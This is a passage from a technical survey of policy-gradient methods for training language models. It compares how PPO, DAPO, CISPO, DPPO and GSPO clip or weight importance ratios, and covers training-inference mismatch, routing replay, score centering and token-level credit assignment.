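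PPO doesn't enforce a limit on D. It tests the ratio before each step, so a single step can move the ratio far outside the interval. In the earlier REINFORCE example, one update at a learning rate of 1 raised the irrelevant token's probability from 0.30 to 0.46, a ratio of about 1.5. Clipping has no effect on that first update, when the ratio is still 1. Once the ratio is outside the interval, the token's gradient is zero, so it doesn't move the ratio back, and updates to other tokens can push it further out because all tokens share the same weights. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cites earlier studies that found PPO can't enforce a strict trust region, even though it consistently increases the reward.

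The limit also resets with each batch, because μ is then the newer policy. Over many batches, the policy can move any distance. The KL penalty against the reference policy discourages this drift.

Clipping also biases the gradient. Suppose the model makes one choice between A, which has reward 1, and B, which has reward 0. The probability of A was 0.6 when the responses were generated and is now 0.7. With a baseline of 0.6, the advantages are 0.4 for A and −0.6 for B. The ratio for A is 1.17, which is inside the clipping interval, but the ratio for B is 0.75, so PPO drops every response with B from the gradient. The gradient estimate averages 0.084, while the true gradient is 0.21. If the probability of A rises to 0.75, PPO drops both kinds of response and the estimate is zero, although choosing A more often would still raise the expected reward. In this example, the bias only makes the step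 smaller. In a long response, clipping can remove some tokens and keep others, which can also change the step's direction.

Schulman and colleagues tested whether the limit is worth this bias on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1:

| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
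| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Best KL penalty against the sampling policy | 0.74 |

The negative score comes largely from one task, on which the unclipped objective scored far below the random policy. The policies were networks with two layers of 64 units that produced continuous movements, so these results give no particular reason to use 0.2 for a model that chooses among 150,000 tokens.

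### The same ratio means different things for rare and common tokens

With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, PPO stops raising a token with probability 0.001 when it reaches 0.0012. A token with probability 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so the upper limit never applies to it or to any other token that starts above 0.833. *BandPO* (2026) points out that a fixed ratio interval allows changes in proportion to a token's old probability, so the room for a token to grow shrinks towards zero as its old probability does.

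The rare token also reaches its clipping limit much sooner than a confident one. Raising the ratio to 1.2 takes a logit increase of 0.18 for a token that starts at a probability of 0.001, and 1.79 for one that starts at 0.8. If only the token's own logit moves, the more probable token needs over a hundred times as much training on that token, because its gradient starts small and keeps shrinking.

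Qi and colleagues found that the tokens PPO-style clipping removed mostly had probabilities below 0.15 and often came from high-entropy positions. They also listed the tokens it removed most often while they trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics. The lists include digits, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", which the researchers consider important for reasoning, but also "the" and the comma. The lists rank tokens by raw counts, so common tokens would appear on them even if clipping removed every token at the same rate.

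In a second, more informative experiment, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO, with both clipping limits removed only for tokens whose probability at generation was below 0.1. This made training substantially faster and worked better than removing either limit alone. Removing only the upper limit for these tokens kept entropy high but gave no significant gain in speed. Removing only the lower limit sped up early training, but performance later dropped as entropy collapsed.

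### A higher upper limit

*DAPO* gives the two ends of the interval separate settings:

clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)

*DAPO* (2025) reports that in its first experiments with ordinary PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the responses in some groups became nearly identical. Raising ε_high while leaving ε_low alone increased entropy and made samples more diverse. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also reports that this change helps retain entropy.

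Raising ε_high from 0.2 to 0.28, the value Qi and colleagues used in their smaller runs, has a small effect in one batch that accumulates over many, because the limit resets with each batch. For a token with probability 0.001, the limit in the first batch rises from 0.0012 to 0.00128. If the token's ratio rose to the limit in every batch, its probability would take 26 batches to get from 0.001 to 0.1 with a ratio limit of 1.2, and 19 with a limit of 1.28.

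*DAPO* keeps the lower limit because relaxing it would push the probabilities of some tokens to zero, and the model would stop sampling them. Qi and colleagues' experiment supports this concern for removing only the lower limit, which made entropy collapse, but not for removing both limits. Higher entropy isn't a benefit in itself. In their larger runs, GRPO with the higher upper limit consistently ended with what they call excessively high entropy.

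### CISPO: cap the weight, keep the gradient

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) starts from a similar complaint, that PPO clipped out certain tokens with high ratios after the first update and they then contributed nothing to the rest. Its method, CISPO, limits the ratio but not the gradient:

L_CISPO(θ) = E[Σ_t sg(min(ρ_t, C)) · A_t · log π_θ(y_t | s_t)]

C is the cap, and sg blocks the derivative as before. The formula omits the division by the number of tokens. The token's gradient is min(ρ_t, C) · A_t times its score, so it is zero only when the advantage is zero. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) uses the same update under the name truncated importance sampling. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a later version in which the lower bound on the weight is zero, so a token that has become improbable gets a correspondingly small weight.

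*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the cap reduces variance but adds bias. This bias differs from PPO's. In the example where PPO's estimate fell to 0.084, both ratios are far below a cap of 3, so CISPO gives the true slope of 0.21. With this cap, CISPO introduces bias only for tokens whose probability has more than tripled. The drawback is that CISPO never stops updating a token, so if the token's advantage is positive, its probability keeps rising for as long as training on the batch continues.

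### Testing the change in probability

Qi and colleagues keep PPO's mask but replace the ratio test. Their method, DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), removes a token's gradient if

A_t > 0, ρ_t > 1 and D_t > δ, or A_t < 0, ρ_t < 1 and D_t > δ

where D_t measures how far the next-token distribution at that prefix has moved since generation, by total variation or KL divergence. PPO's test, |ρ_t − 1| ≤ ε, is closely related to total variation, since averaging |ρ_t − 1| over tokens sampled from μ gives exactly twice the total variation distance. PPO in effect estimates that average from a single token.

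Storing the full distribution for every token takes too much memory, so the paper uses two approximations. The top-K version compares the two policies' probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, the sampled token, and all other tokens grouped together. In one run, the top 20 held 99.4% of the probability at the start and 99.9% after 100 steps. The binary version uses only two categories, the sampled token and all other tokens, so its total variation is |π_θ(y_t | s_t) − μ(y_t | s_t)|. Requiring |π − μ| ≤ δ is the same as requiring |ρ − 1| ≤ δ/μ, so this is ratio clipping with a limit that depends on the token's probability under μ. With δ = 0.15, a token with probability 0.001 can rise to 0.151 before the mask applies.

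The table gives the factor that multiplies A times the score under each method:

| Probability at generation → now | Sign of A | ρ | PPO, ε = 0.2 | ε_high = 0.28 | CISPO, C = 3 | DPPO, binary, δ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 → 0.01 | + | 100 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 100 |
| 0.40 → 0.50 | + | 1.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 → 0.80 | − | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 0.50 → 0.10 | − | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

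Qi and colleagues use the probabilities in the first and third rows to argue that PPO is too strict with rare tokens and too lenient with common ones. The claim about common tokens can't explain the results of their main total-variation runs, most of which used δ = 0.2. PPO's lower limit of 0.8 applies once a token has lost a fifth of its probability, which is a drop of at most 0.2. The new mask was therefore looser than PPO's for all tokens losing probability, and would have allowed even the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. The KL version, with δ = 0.05, is stricter than PPO on common tokens that are losing probability. It stops a token that started at 0.9 at about 0.78, compared with 0.72 under PPO. Since both versions beat the baselines, most of the benefit probably comes from loosening the limit on rare tokens.

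Two other papers from 2026 challenge parts of PPO that DPPO kept. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (2026) examines the use of the sampled token's ratio to judge whether an update will move the whole distribution further from the old one. This judgment can be wrong. Suppose "yes", "no" and "maybe" had probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at generation and now have 0.8, 0.08 and 0.12. A sampled "maybe" with a positive advantage has a ratio of 1.2, so DPPO treats the update as moving away from the old distribution, and the full version would block it because the total variation is 0.22. But a REINFORCE step would mostly take probability from "yes" and bring the distribution closer to the old one. The paper derives a direction test from the divergence itself.

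*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* argues against using the same δ at every position. Qi and colleagues' proof gives some support for this, because it multiplies a change at position t by the number of tokens that can still follow. An early change affects more of the response than a late one.

### Comparisons under the same conditions

Qi and colleagues first compared the methods on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve, so a stable algorithm should reach 100% training accuracy. For each batch, they sampled eight responses to each of 64 problems and made four updates. DPPO stayed stable and came close to a perfect reward. CISPO with a cap of 3 collapsed, and importance weighting with neither a cap nor a mask collapsed later. The researchers tentatively attribute CISPO's earlier collapse to the cap shrinking the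 signal from rare tokens.

They then looked for the smallest mask that would keep the unlimited version from collapsing. It was enough to block updates with negative advantages on tokens whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more, which were at most 0.5% of all updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose to prevent collapse. Training in this setting evidently requires some limit on how far updates can lower the probability of a previously likely token, but that limit can be far looser than PPO's.

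The larger comparison covered five configurations of Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. All methods shared the same data and settings and capped ρ at 5, so the mask was the main difference. DPPO learned faster than the GRPO version with the higher upper limit and finished with better AIME scores in all five. CISPO collapsed in one configuration and declined in another, and GRPO collapsed in a third. The binary and top-K versions of DPPO did about equally well where both were tested, so measuring changes in probability instead of ratios seems to matter more than looking at the whole distribution.

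After 150 steps of training a four-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model, DPPO reached a reward of 51.3 and GRPO reached 36.7. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares open-ended answers, DPPO's length-adjusted win rate was 80.9% and GRPO's was 77.1%. DPPO's reward rose to 70.3 by step 450, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval because faster optimisation also led to faster exploitation of the reward model's errors.

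The new method's developers ran these tests themselves, and they used low numerical precision in the stability runs to expose problems. Other evidence on CISPO is more favourable. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues found that CISPO had the best asymptotic performance of the recent algorithms. That study came before DPPO, so it doesn't contradict these tests on which of the two methods is better. Together, the results suggest that CISPO's stability depends on the set-up. MiniMax continued to use CISPO for its M2 models.

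### Does training close to on-policy need clipping?

If each batch is used for only one update, PPO's mask never removes any token's gradient, so the mask's shape doesn't matter. With a few small updates per batch, most ratios stay close to 1 and the shape should matter little. Qi and colleagues conclude that a trust region is essential even at very small learning rates, but all their stability runs made four updates per batch. Their results show that drift within a batch can destabilize training, but leave open whether training with one update per batch needs any limit.

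The on-policy runs by Shah and colleagues were stable even though clipping would have had no effect in them, which suggests that training often doesn't need clipping. Staying on-policy makes training slower, because the hardware must finish generating new responses before each update.

Lambert recommends checking whether clipping matters in a particular run by tracking the fraction of tokens whose gradient it sets to zero. If the fraction is zero, clipping has no effect, and he takes a fraction above 50% as a sign that the policy is changing too fast.

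## When is it valid to correct token by token for responses sampled from another policy?

PPO, GRPO and CISPO weight each token by its own importance ratio. This is a good approximation only if the total difference between the two policies over the whole response is small. Longer responses tend to increase that total, as do differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them.

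### The exact correction

For responses sampled from μ, the exact gradient is

∇J(θ) = E[ρ(y) · R(x, y) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | s_t)]

where ρ(y) is the whole-response importance ratio, the product of all the token ratios:

ρ(y) = ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_T

Every token's score gets this same weight. The estimate is unbiased as long as μ could have produced every response that π_θ can.

The product of the per-token ratios becomes unusable for long responses. A ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens multiplies to about 21,000, while a ratio of 0.99 on each gives about 0.00004. If a batch contains one response of each kind, the second has almost no influence on the update.

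Real ratios fall on both sides of 1, but their product can still vary widely. Suppose the sampling policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability at each of 1,000 positions, and the current policy gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The token ratios are 1.1 and 0.9, and their mean square is 1.01. The whole-response ratio averages 1, but its mean square is 1.01^1000, again about 21,000. By the usual rule for effective sample size, an estimate from 21,000 of these responses is about as precise as an estimate from one response sampled from the current policy. The median response has a weight of about 0.007, and a few rare responses with very large weights account for most of the average. Han and Hu warn that the ratios can span several orders of magnitude in long agentic traces, where a model acts over many steps.

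### The token-level objective as a first-order approximation

Zheng and colleagues of the Qwen team derive the token-level correction from the exact one. Write each token ratio as 1 + δ_t and multiply out the product:

ρ(y) = 1 + Σ_t δ_t + Σ_{j<t} δ_j δ_t + …

Dropping every term with two or more δs leaves 1 + Σ_t δ_t, which is Σ_t ρ_t plus a constant. Multiplying this by the reward R and averaging gives PPO's objective before clipping, with R in place of the advantage. The gradient therefore includes only each token's own ratio as a factor on its score, along with the reward.

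With a ratio of 1.01 on each of 1,000 tokens, the approximation gives 1 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 11, while the exact product is about 21,000. The approximation leaves out the products of the ratios' deviations from 1, which would add about 50 for the 499,500 pairs of tokens alone. With a ratio of 1.0001 on each token, the approximation gives 1.100 and the exact product is 1.105. The same difference per token can therefore have little effect on the approximation in a short response but make it invalid in a long one.

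The approximation is also less accurate for the gradient than for the objective. To first order, the exact weight on token t's score is 1 + δ_1 + … + δ_T, but the token-level gradient uses only 1 + δ_t. Plain REINFORCE on the old responses uses a weight of 1 and has an error of the same order, so the expansion alone doesn't justify including the token ratio. A better reason to include it is that it keeps the average score at zero at every prefix, which matters a great deal for stability.

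### What the approximation ignores

The exact weight on token t's score has three factors:

(ρ_1 · … · ρ_{t−1}) · ρ_t · (ρ_{t+1} · … · ρ_T)

The first factor corrects for how often the current policy reaches the prefix, the second for how often it picks this token there, and the third for how it would continue after the token. Token-level correction keeps only the second. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that a principled off-policy gradient also needs the first. *Regularized Score Centering* emphasises the third, because a token's value can depend on which policy finishes the response.

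Suppose a two-token response earns 1 if it is AA and 0 otherwise. The sampling policy picks A with probability 0.5 at the first position and, after an A, 0.5 at the second. The current policy's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6. The average gradients are:

| Weight on each score | First logit | Second logit, after an A |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-response ratio (exact) | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Token ratio | 0.080 | 0.120 |
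| No ratio | 0.050 | 0.100 |

With token ratios, the first entry is too small because the sampling policy completes a good start 50% of the time, while the current policy does so 60% of the time. The second entry is too small because the sampling policy reaches the prefix A in 50% of its responses, while the current policy reaches it in 80%.

Han and Hu also point out that the theory behind the token-level objective guarantees, at best, an improvement over the *sampling* policy. If that policy is a less accurate copy of the model being trained, an update can improve on the copy and still make the model worse.

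### Stale weights and mismatched software

Zheng and colleagues separate the token ratio into two parts:

ρ_t = [π_old(y_t | s_t) / μ(y_t | s_t)] · [π_θ(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t)]

Here π_old uses the weights that generated the response, but the training software computes π_old's probabilities. The first part measures the numerical mismatch between the sampling software and the training software, and the second measures how stale the weights are.

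Staleness comes from repeated updates on one batch and from asynchronous training, where generation continues while the weights change, so several versions of the model may write parts of one response. Marek and Ryabinin (2026) note in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that some coding episodes finish in minutes while others take hours or even days.

The numerical mismatch exists even when the weights are identical. Programs built to generate text quickly, such as vLLM and SGLang, round numbers at different points and add them in different orders than programs that compute gradients, such as Megatron and FSDP. In one four-bit format, for example, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 equals 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) equals 2. Marek and Ryabinin say that running both programs in FP16, a more precise 16-bit format than the usual BF16, greatly reduces the mismatch without eliminating it.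 Always adding in the same order removes one cause, but it is slower and takes much engineering work.

The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models. In each expert layer, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts the router picks, and the change affects every later layer.

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect by comparing the odds that the two programs give to the same sampled token. If the training software's odds are e^ε times the inference software's, the mismatch ratio is

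p + (1 − p) · e^ε

where p is the token's probability in the training software. Doubling the odds gives a ratio of 1.99 for a token with p = 0.01 but only 1.01 for one with p = 0.99. The spread of ε barely depended on p, so large ratios occur mainly on unlikely tokens. In an ordinary dense model, ε stayed close to zero. In the mixture-of-experts model, a small share of tokens had very large values, and more so when the programs chose different experts in more layers. For a trained model of this kind, the paper's bound on gradient variance with exact token ratios was over twenty times the bound without any.

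### Routing replay

Routing replay records which experts processed each token and reuses them during training. Zheng and colleagues distinguish two versions. R2 replays the experts that the training software selected with the old weights, so later updates can't change the routing. R3 replays the experts that the inference software used to generate the response, so it also removes routing differences between the two programs. *T1* (2026), a report on training an agent to work in a computer terminal, describes an implementation of R3 that replays the selection of experts but still computes their relative weights from the current router.

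Both versions introduce bias because they optimise the model with a prescribed choice of experts, whereas in use the router selects them freely. At the first update on a batch, R2 leaves the routing unchanged because the old and current weights are the same, but R3 can change it even then.

### The Qwen experiments

To test these ideas, Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, after some supervised fine-tuning. They trained it on 4,096 mathematics problems with rewards of 0 or 1 and allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens. Each update used 1,024 responses, 16 for each of 64 prompts. They ran inference in an 8-bit format (FP8) and training in BF16 to make the mismatch large. They evaluated the model on 90 competition problems, with 32 attempts at each.

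Their basic algorithm, MiniRL, is REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline, token ratios capped at 5, and a PPO-style mask. The mask tests only the staleness part of the ratio, so a numerical mismatch alone can't trigger it. They varied the number of updates per batch from one to eight:

| Updates per batch | Best recipe | Results of other choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Token ratios, no replay | Without ratios, training collapsed quickly and entropy dropped sharply |
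| 2 | Token ratios, clipping and R2 | Without clipping or replay, training collapsed early |
| 4 or 8 | Token ratios, clipping and R3 | R2 reached a slightly lower peak and then became unstable |

With one update per batch, the weights aren't stale, so the token ratio corrects only the software mismatch. Training still collapsed without the ratio, even when R3 was added. With the ratio, R3 reduced the measured mismatch but didn't improve performance. R3's benefit seems to outweigh its bias only when later updates would otherwise change the routing a lot.

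Zheng and colleagues conclude that only objectives that preserve the first-order approximation improve stability and performance. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because dividing by response length breaks the approximation and lowered benchmark scores, but training remained stable. Their result for R3 contradicts an earlier study that found gains in on-policy training. They suggest that the earlier runs were too short, at 180 steps or fewer, and had less mismatch because they generated responses in BF16.

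### GSPO averages the ratio over the response

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed a different compromise, GSPO. It uses the geometric mean of a response's token ratios:

s(y) = (ρ_1 · ρ_2 · … · ρ_T)^(1/T)

A ratio of 1.01 on every token gives s = 1.01, whatever the length. GSPO then applies PPO's clipping rule to s, so it keeps or drops the whole response. *HISPO* (2026) writes out the gradient when clipping isn't active:

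s(y) · A · (1/T) · Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | s_t)

All tokens in a response share the same weight, which includes a division by length. *Glasseek* (2026) describes GSPO-token, a variant that allows different advantages for different tokens but is identical to GSPO when all the advantages in a response are equal.

The length-normalised ratio has low variance, but it isn't the correct weight. *VESPO* (2026) points out that this biases the estimator and that GSPO still needs clipping. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the exact weight is about 21,000, while GSPO's is 1.01.

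GSPO's clipping limits are also much narrower than PPO's. Marek and Ryabinin list the defaults as 0.9997 and 1.0004. These limits permit far more total change in longer responses. They allow whole-response ratios from 0.74 to 1.49 for a response of 1,000 tokens, and from 0.05 to 55 for one of 10,000 tokens.

*Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* argues that the average can hide where the mismatch is. If one token in 1,000 has a ratio of 10 and the rest have a ratio of 1, s is 1.0023. With a positive advantage, GSPO drops all 1,000 tokens. If half the tokens have a ratio of 1.5 and the other half have a ratio of 1/1.5, s is exactly 1 and GSPO keeps them all.

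The limits are so narrow that almost every response GSPO keeps has a weight very close to 1, so the weights have little effect. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this with Qwen3-30B-A3B by removing the weights but keeping the response-level clipping. The learning curves mostly overlapped with the originals, so GSPO's stability probably comes from the clipping.

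### Truncated and masked weights

Other methods keep the token ratio but limit its size. Yu and colleagues summarise the main ones, which they apply to the mismatch between the two programs:

- Truncated importance sampling (TIS) replaces a ratio ρ with min(ρ, C), as CISPO does.
- IcePop keeps ρ inside a fixed interval and drops the token outside it. Marek and Ryabinin call this masked importance sampling, or MIS, and use limits of 0.5 and 5.
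- KPop drops a token if a KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities exceeds a threshold.
- Seq-TIS and Seq-MIS apply a cap or mask to the product of the ratios over the whole response.

Truncation understates the contribution of tokens that the current policy would choose much more often than the sampling policy did, and masking removes that contribution. Both biases mostly affect unlikely tokens, because the same change in odds produces a larger probability ratio for them.

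Yu and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling, which caps the ratio at 1 + λ(1 − p). With λ = 1, the cap is 1.99 for a token with p = 0.01 and 1.1 for one with p = 0.9. This limits ε at the same value for likely and unlikely tokens. On three mixture-of-experts models, the method had the highest average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks of the methods they tested. Raising very small ratios reduced accuracy. Ratios below 1 can't make the variance explode, so there is little reason to adjust them.

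### A one-token case: drift and signal

Limiting the ratios has another effect, which a one-token example can show. Suppose the sampling policy picks A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, while the current policy gives each a probability of 0.5. The ratios are 2.5 for A and 0.625 for B. The score for A's logit is 0.5 if the token is A and −0.5 if it is B.

Marek and Ryabinin use the covariance identity to split the average update at a prefix into two parts:

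average update = (average reward) · (average weighted score) + covariance of reward and weighted score

They call the first part drift and the second part signal. When the ratios are exact, the average weighted score is zero, so there is no drift. The last column below gives the signal when A earns 1 and B earns 0:

| Weighting rule | Weights on A and B | Average weighted score | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
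| Exact token ratio | 2.5 and 0.625 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Truncated at 2 | 2 and 0.625 | −0.05 | 0.21 |
| Masked outside 0.5 to 2 | 0 and 0.625 | −0.25 | 0.05 |
| No ratio | 1 and 1 | −0.30 | 0.16 |

A group-mean baseline doesn't remove the drift. Suppose this token comes late in a response. Half the responses already contain a correct proof and will earn 1, the other half contain a fatal mistake and will earn 0, and choosing A or B doesn't change the reward. The group mean is close to 0.5, so the advantage is 0.5 after a correct proof and −0.5 after a mistake. With truncation, the average update to A's logit is −0.025 after a correct proof and +0.025 after a mistake, but it should be zero in both cases.

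After the correct proof, this update moves A's probability towards the sampling policy's value of 0.2. Marek and Ryabinin describe this as distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. The updates would eventually stop if the sampling policy were fixed, but here it is a slightly inaccurate copy of the model being trained. If rounding always makes A less likely in the copy, training lowers A's probability towards the copy's value, and the next copy starts from that lower value and reduces it again, so the error accumulates. This explanation fits both the quick collapse in the Qwen experiments that omitted the ratio and the stability of supervised training on texts from a completely different model.

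### Score centering

Marek and Ryabinin remove the drift by subtracting the average score under the sampling policy:

∇log π_θ(y_t | s_t) − Σ_a μ(a | s_t) · ∇log π_θ(a | s_t)

Score centering replaces the d − p in ordinary REINFORCE's logit gradient with d − q, where q is the sampling policy's probability vector. In the example, the centered score is 0.8 for A and −0.2 for B, which averages 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0. The result is the same whatever the average reward from that prefix. An exact value function would also cancel the drift, because advantages average zero at each prefix, but score centering doesn't need a critic.

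Centering does not change the signal in the table. Without ratios, the signal is 0.16 instead of 0.25 because the covariance is still measured under the sampling policy. Centering the truncated score removes the drift and gives a signal of 0.21.

Storing the sampling policy's full distribution would take about 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. Marek and Ryabinin instead store the log-probabilities of the 128 most likely tokens and use the current policy's rescaled probabilities for the rest. This added less than 1% to the running time.

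### When centering is redundant

Han and Hu work out when centering is needed in addition to a group-mean baseline. With token ratios that have been truncated, masked or clipped, the baseline alone generally leaves a bias of

Cov(R, Σ_t s̄(s_t))

where s̄(s_t) is the average weighted score at prefix s_t. The bias vanishes if the ratios are exact. Otherwise, it arises because different responses pass through different prefixes. In the example above, the average is −0.05 in one logit after a correct proof and −0.05 in another after a mistake, assuming each prefix has its own logit.

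With whole-response ratios, the average weighted score is a single vector for the prompt, even after truncation. The group-mean advantages sum to zero, so this vector cancels exactly in every group, and subtracting it beforehand doesn't change the update.

This doesn't make truncated whole-response ratios unbiased. For whole responses, Han and Hu's target is the covariance of the reward with the weighted score, which equals the true gradient only if the ratios are exact or the two policies agree. In the example, giving every response a weight of 1 leaves an average update of −0.15 after a correct proof, although the token doesn't matter. Centering separately at each prefix would remove this average update. The same applies approximately to GSPO, whose weights are close to 1.

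### How much does centering help?

Marek and Ryabinin tested correction methods on the same REINFORCE objective, with one update per batch. In one test, they added random noise to the sampling policy's weights for a 600-million-parameter model, and at the highest noise level only runs with score centering trained stably. In another, they refreshed the sampling policy only every 64 updates, and score centering combined with truncated or masked ratios did best. PPO and DAPO did not collapse when the sampling policy was this stale, but they did collapse under numerical errors.

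They also trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on mathematics with three levels of numerical precision in the inference software. The KV cache stores intermediate results for earlier tokens. The table gives accuracy on the training problems:

| Precision of the inference software | No correction | TIS | Score centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 58% | similar | similar |
| FP8, with a 4-bit KV cache | collapsed within 200 steps | 51% | 52% |
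| 8-bit integers, with a 4-bit KV cache | below 5% | 12% | 30% |

The advantage over TIS appears only at the most severe setting, where the comparison uses four runs with centering and three with TIS. Most of the other methods had a single run.

The first row seems to contradict the Qwen experiments, in which an uncorrected run with FP8 generation collapsed quickly. Marek and Ryabinin limited responses to 1,024 tokens, 1/32 of the Qwen limit, and trained for 800 steps. They expect the mismatch to grow with response length, and milder mismatches to take longer to cause problems. Response length is a plausible reason for the difference, but neither paper tests it directly. MiniRL's stability suggests that the drift left by a cap of 5 can be small enough to tolerate.

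*Regularized Score Centering* found cases where centering isn't enough. It adds a KL penalty for moving away from the *sampling* policy, which keeps the prefixes and continuations in the data more representative. On mathematics with a dense model, the penalty changed final accuracy by less than one percentage point. In agentic tasks, an action can open up different choices later, so its value depends more on which policy continues. On AppWorld, an agentic test of using software applications, combining the penalty with centering and TIS raised the average score by 14.3% over centering with or without TIS.

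The paper also disputes the 128-token approximation. It made an unbiased estimate of the average score from extra tokens drawn at random from the sampling policy. Every version it tested ended with a higher evaluation score than the 128-token method. Marek and Ryabinin had found that even 32 stored tokens matched the full calculation, so the approximation may be adequate in some settings but not others.

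### What recent models use

Developers of open-weight models have not settled on one estimator. Qwen says GSPO was the basis for improvements in its Qwen3 models, though the later Qwen experiments used token ratios and token-level clipping. MiniMax's 2026 report on its M2 models describes CISPO. The Ling team used IcePop to train a trillion-parameter reasoning model and described KPop in 2026. Yu and colleagues list the team's reports among the sources of the two methods.

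Published recipes for agents vary as well. *Glasseek* bases its search agent on GSPO, and *T1* uses R3 routing replay. *Let It Flow* (2025), the report on the ROME model, starts from REINFORCE, adds truncated ratios for stale responses and handles the software mismatch separately. Precise software alone may not prevent divergence at scale. According to Marek and Ryabinin, Microsoft's 2026 report on MAI-Thinking-1 describes runs that diverged even though the team tried to minimise the mismatch and generated responses in BF16.

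Developers of closed models disclose much less. For example, OpenAI's o1 system card says the model was trained to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning, but it doesn't give the gradient estimator, the level at which any importance ratios apply, the clipping limits or how stale the responses could be. So outsiders can't tell whether the largest closed models use any of these corrections.

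## If every token gets the same advantage, how does the model learn which tokens mattered?

The words "let us now" in a correct proof get the same positive advantage as the decisive substitution when the baseline is a group average. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, with a single reward at the end, GRPO separates good responses from bad ones but does not separate good tokens from bad ones within a response. Models trained this way still get better at reasoning, so some information about individual tokens must reach the weights.

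### What averaging can do

The true advantages along a response add up to its reward minus the prompt's average reward. With the exact mean as the baseline, the shared advantage is therefore

R − V(s_1) = A_1 + A_2 + … + A_T

Each token is given the sum of its own advantage and those of all the other tokens. The earlier advantages are fixed before the model chooses token t, and that token's score averages zero, so their contribution to its update also averages zero. The later advantages average zero whichever token the model chooses. On average, this leaves only the token's own advantage, A_t, times its score, so the expected update is the same as with perfect credit for every token. A filler word with a true advantage of zero gets an average update of zero. Lambert describes what remains as the net vote across the batch.

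Giving every token the same advantage makes each token's update noisy. Suppose the model picks between two continuations with probability 0.5 each, its success rate is about 0.5, and one continuation raises the chance of success by Δ compared with the other. The expected update to that continuation's logit is 0.25Δ, while the estimate from a single response has a standard deviation of about 0.25. The model needs roughly 1/Δ² responses before the standard deviation of the average estimate falls to the size of the expected update, which is 100 responses if Δ is 0.1 and 10,000 if it is 0.01.

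This count also assumes that all those responses face the same choice after the same prefix. In a long response, almost every prefix occurs only once, so the averaging has to happen across similar choices in different responses, through the weights they share.

### How one token's update depends on the others

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*, work out what this sharing does to a single token. Write g_k for the score of token k, A_k for its advantage and η for the learning rate. One gradient step on a batch of N tokens moves the weights by (η/N) Σ_k A_k g_k. To first order, the log-probability of token j changes by the inner product of this movement with g_j:

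Δlog p_j ≈ (η/N) · (A_j ‖g_j‖² + Σ_{k≠j} A_k ⟨g_j, g_k⟩)

The term with A_j is the effect of training on the token itself, and it always has the same sign as the response's advantage. The sum is the combined effect of training on every other token in the batch. If the sum is negative and outweighs the first term, a token in a correct response can become less likely.

Computing inner products between full gradients is expensive, so Cheng and colleagues use only the gradient of the last matrix. That gradient is the outer product of d − p and the hidden state h, so the inner product splits into two factors:

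⟨g_j, g_k⟩ ≈ ⟨h_j, h_k⟩ · ⟨d_j − p_j, d_k − p_k⟩

The hidden-state factor measures how similar the two contexts are. The other factor is large mainly when both positions produced the same token and neither was confident about it. If the token had probability a at one position and b at the other, this factor is at least (1 − a)(1 − b), which is 0.25 when both are 0.5 and 0.0001 when both are 0.99. (The paper gives this as an equality, which leaves out the overlap between the two distributions on all other tokens. If the model samples "no" twice from the toy distribution, the factor is 1.02, while (1 − a)(1 − b) is 0.57. The missing part is never negative, so the argument survives.)

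For two different tokens, the factor is usually close to zero, because tokens from different places in a batch are rarely alternatives for the same position. It is larger in magnitude when two responses share a prefix and then diverge. If the two responses diverge by taking different tokens that were equally likely and the only options, the factor is −0.5, and penalising the wrong response's token directly raises the probability of the right response's token.

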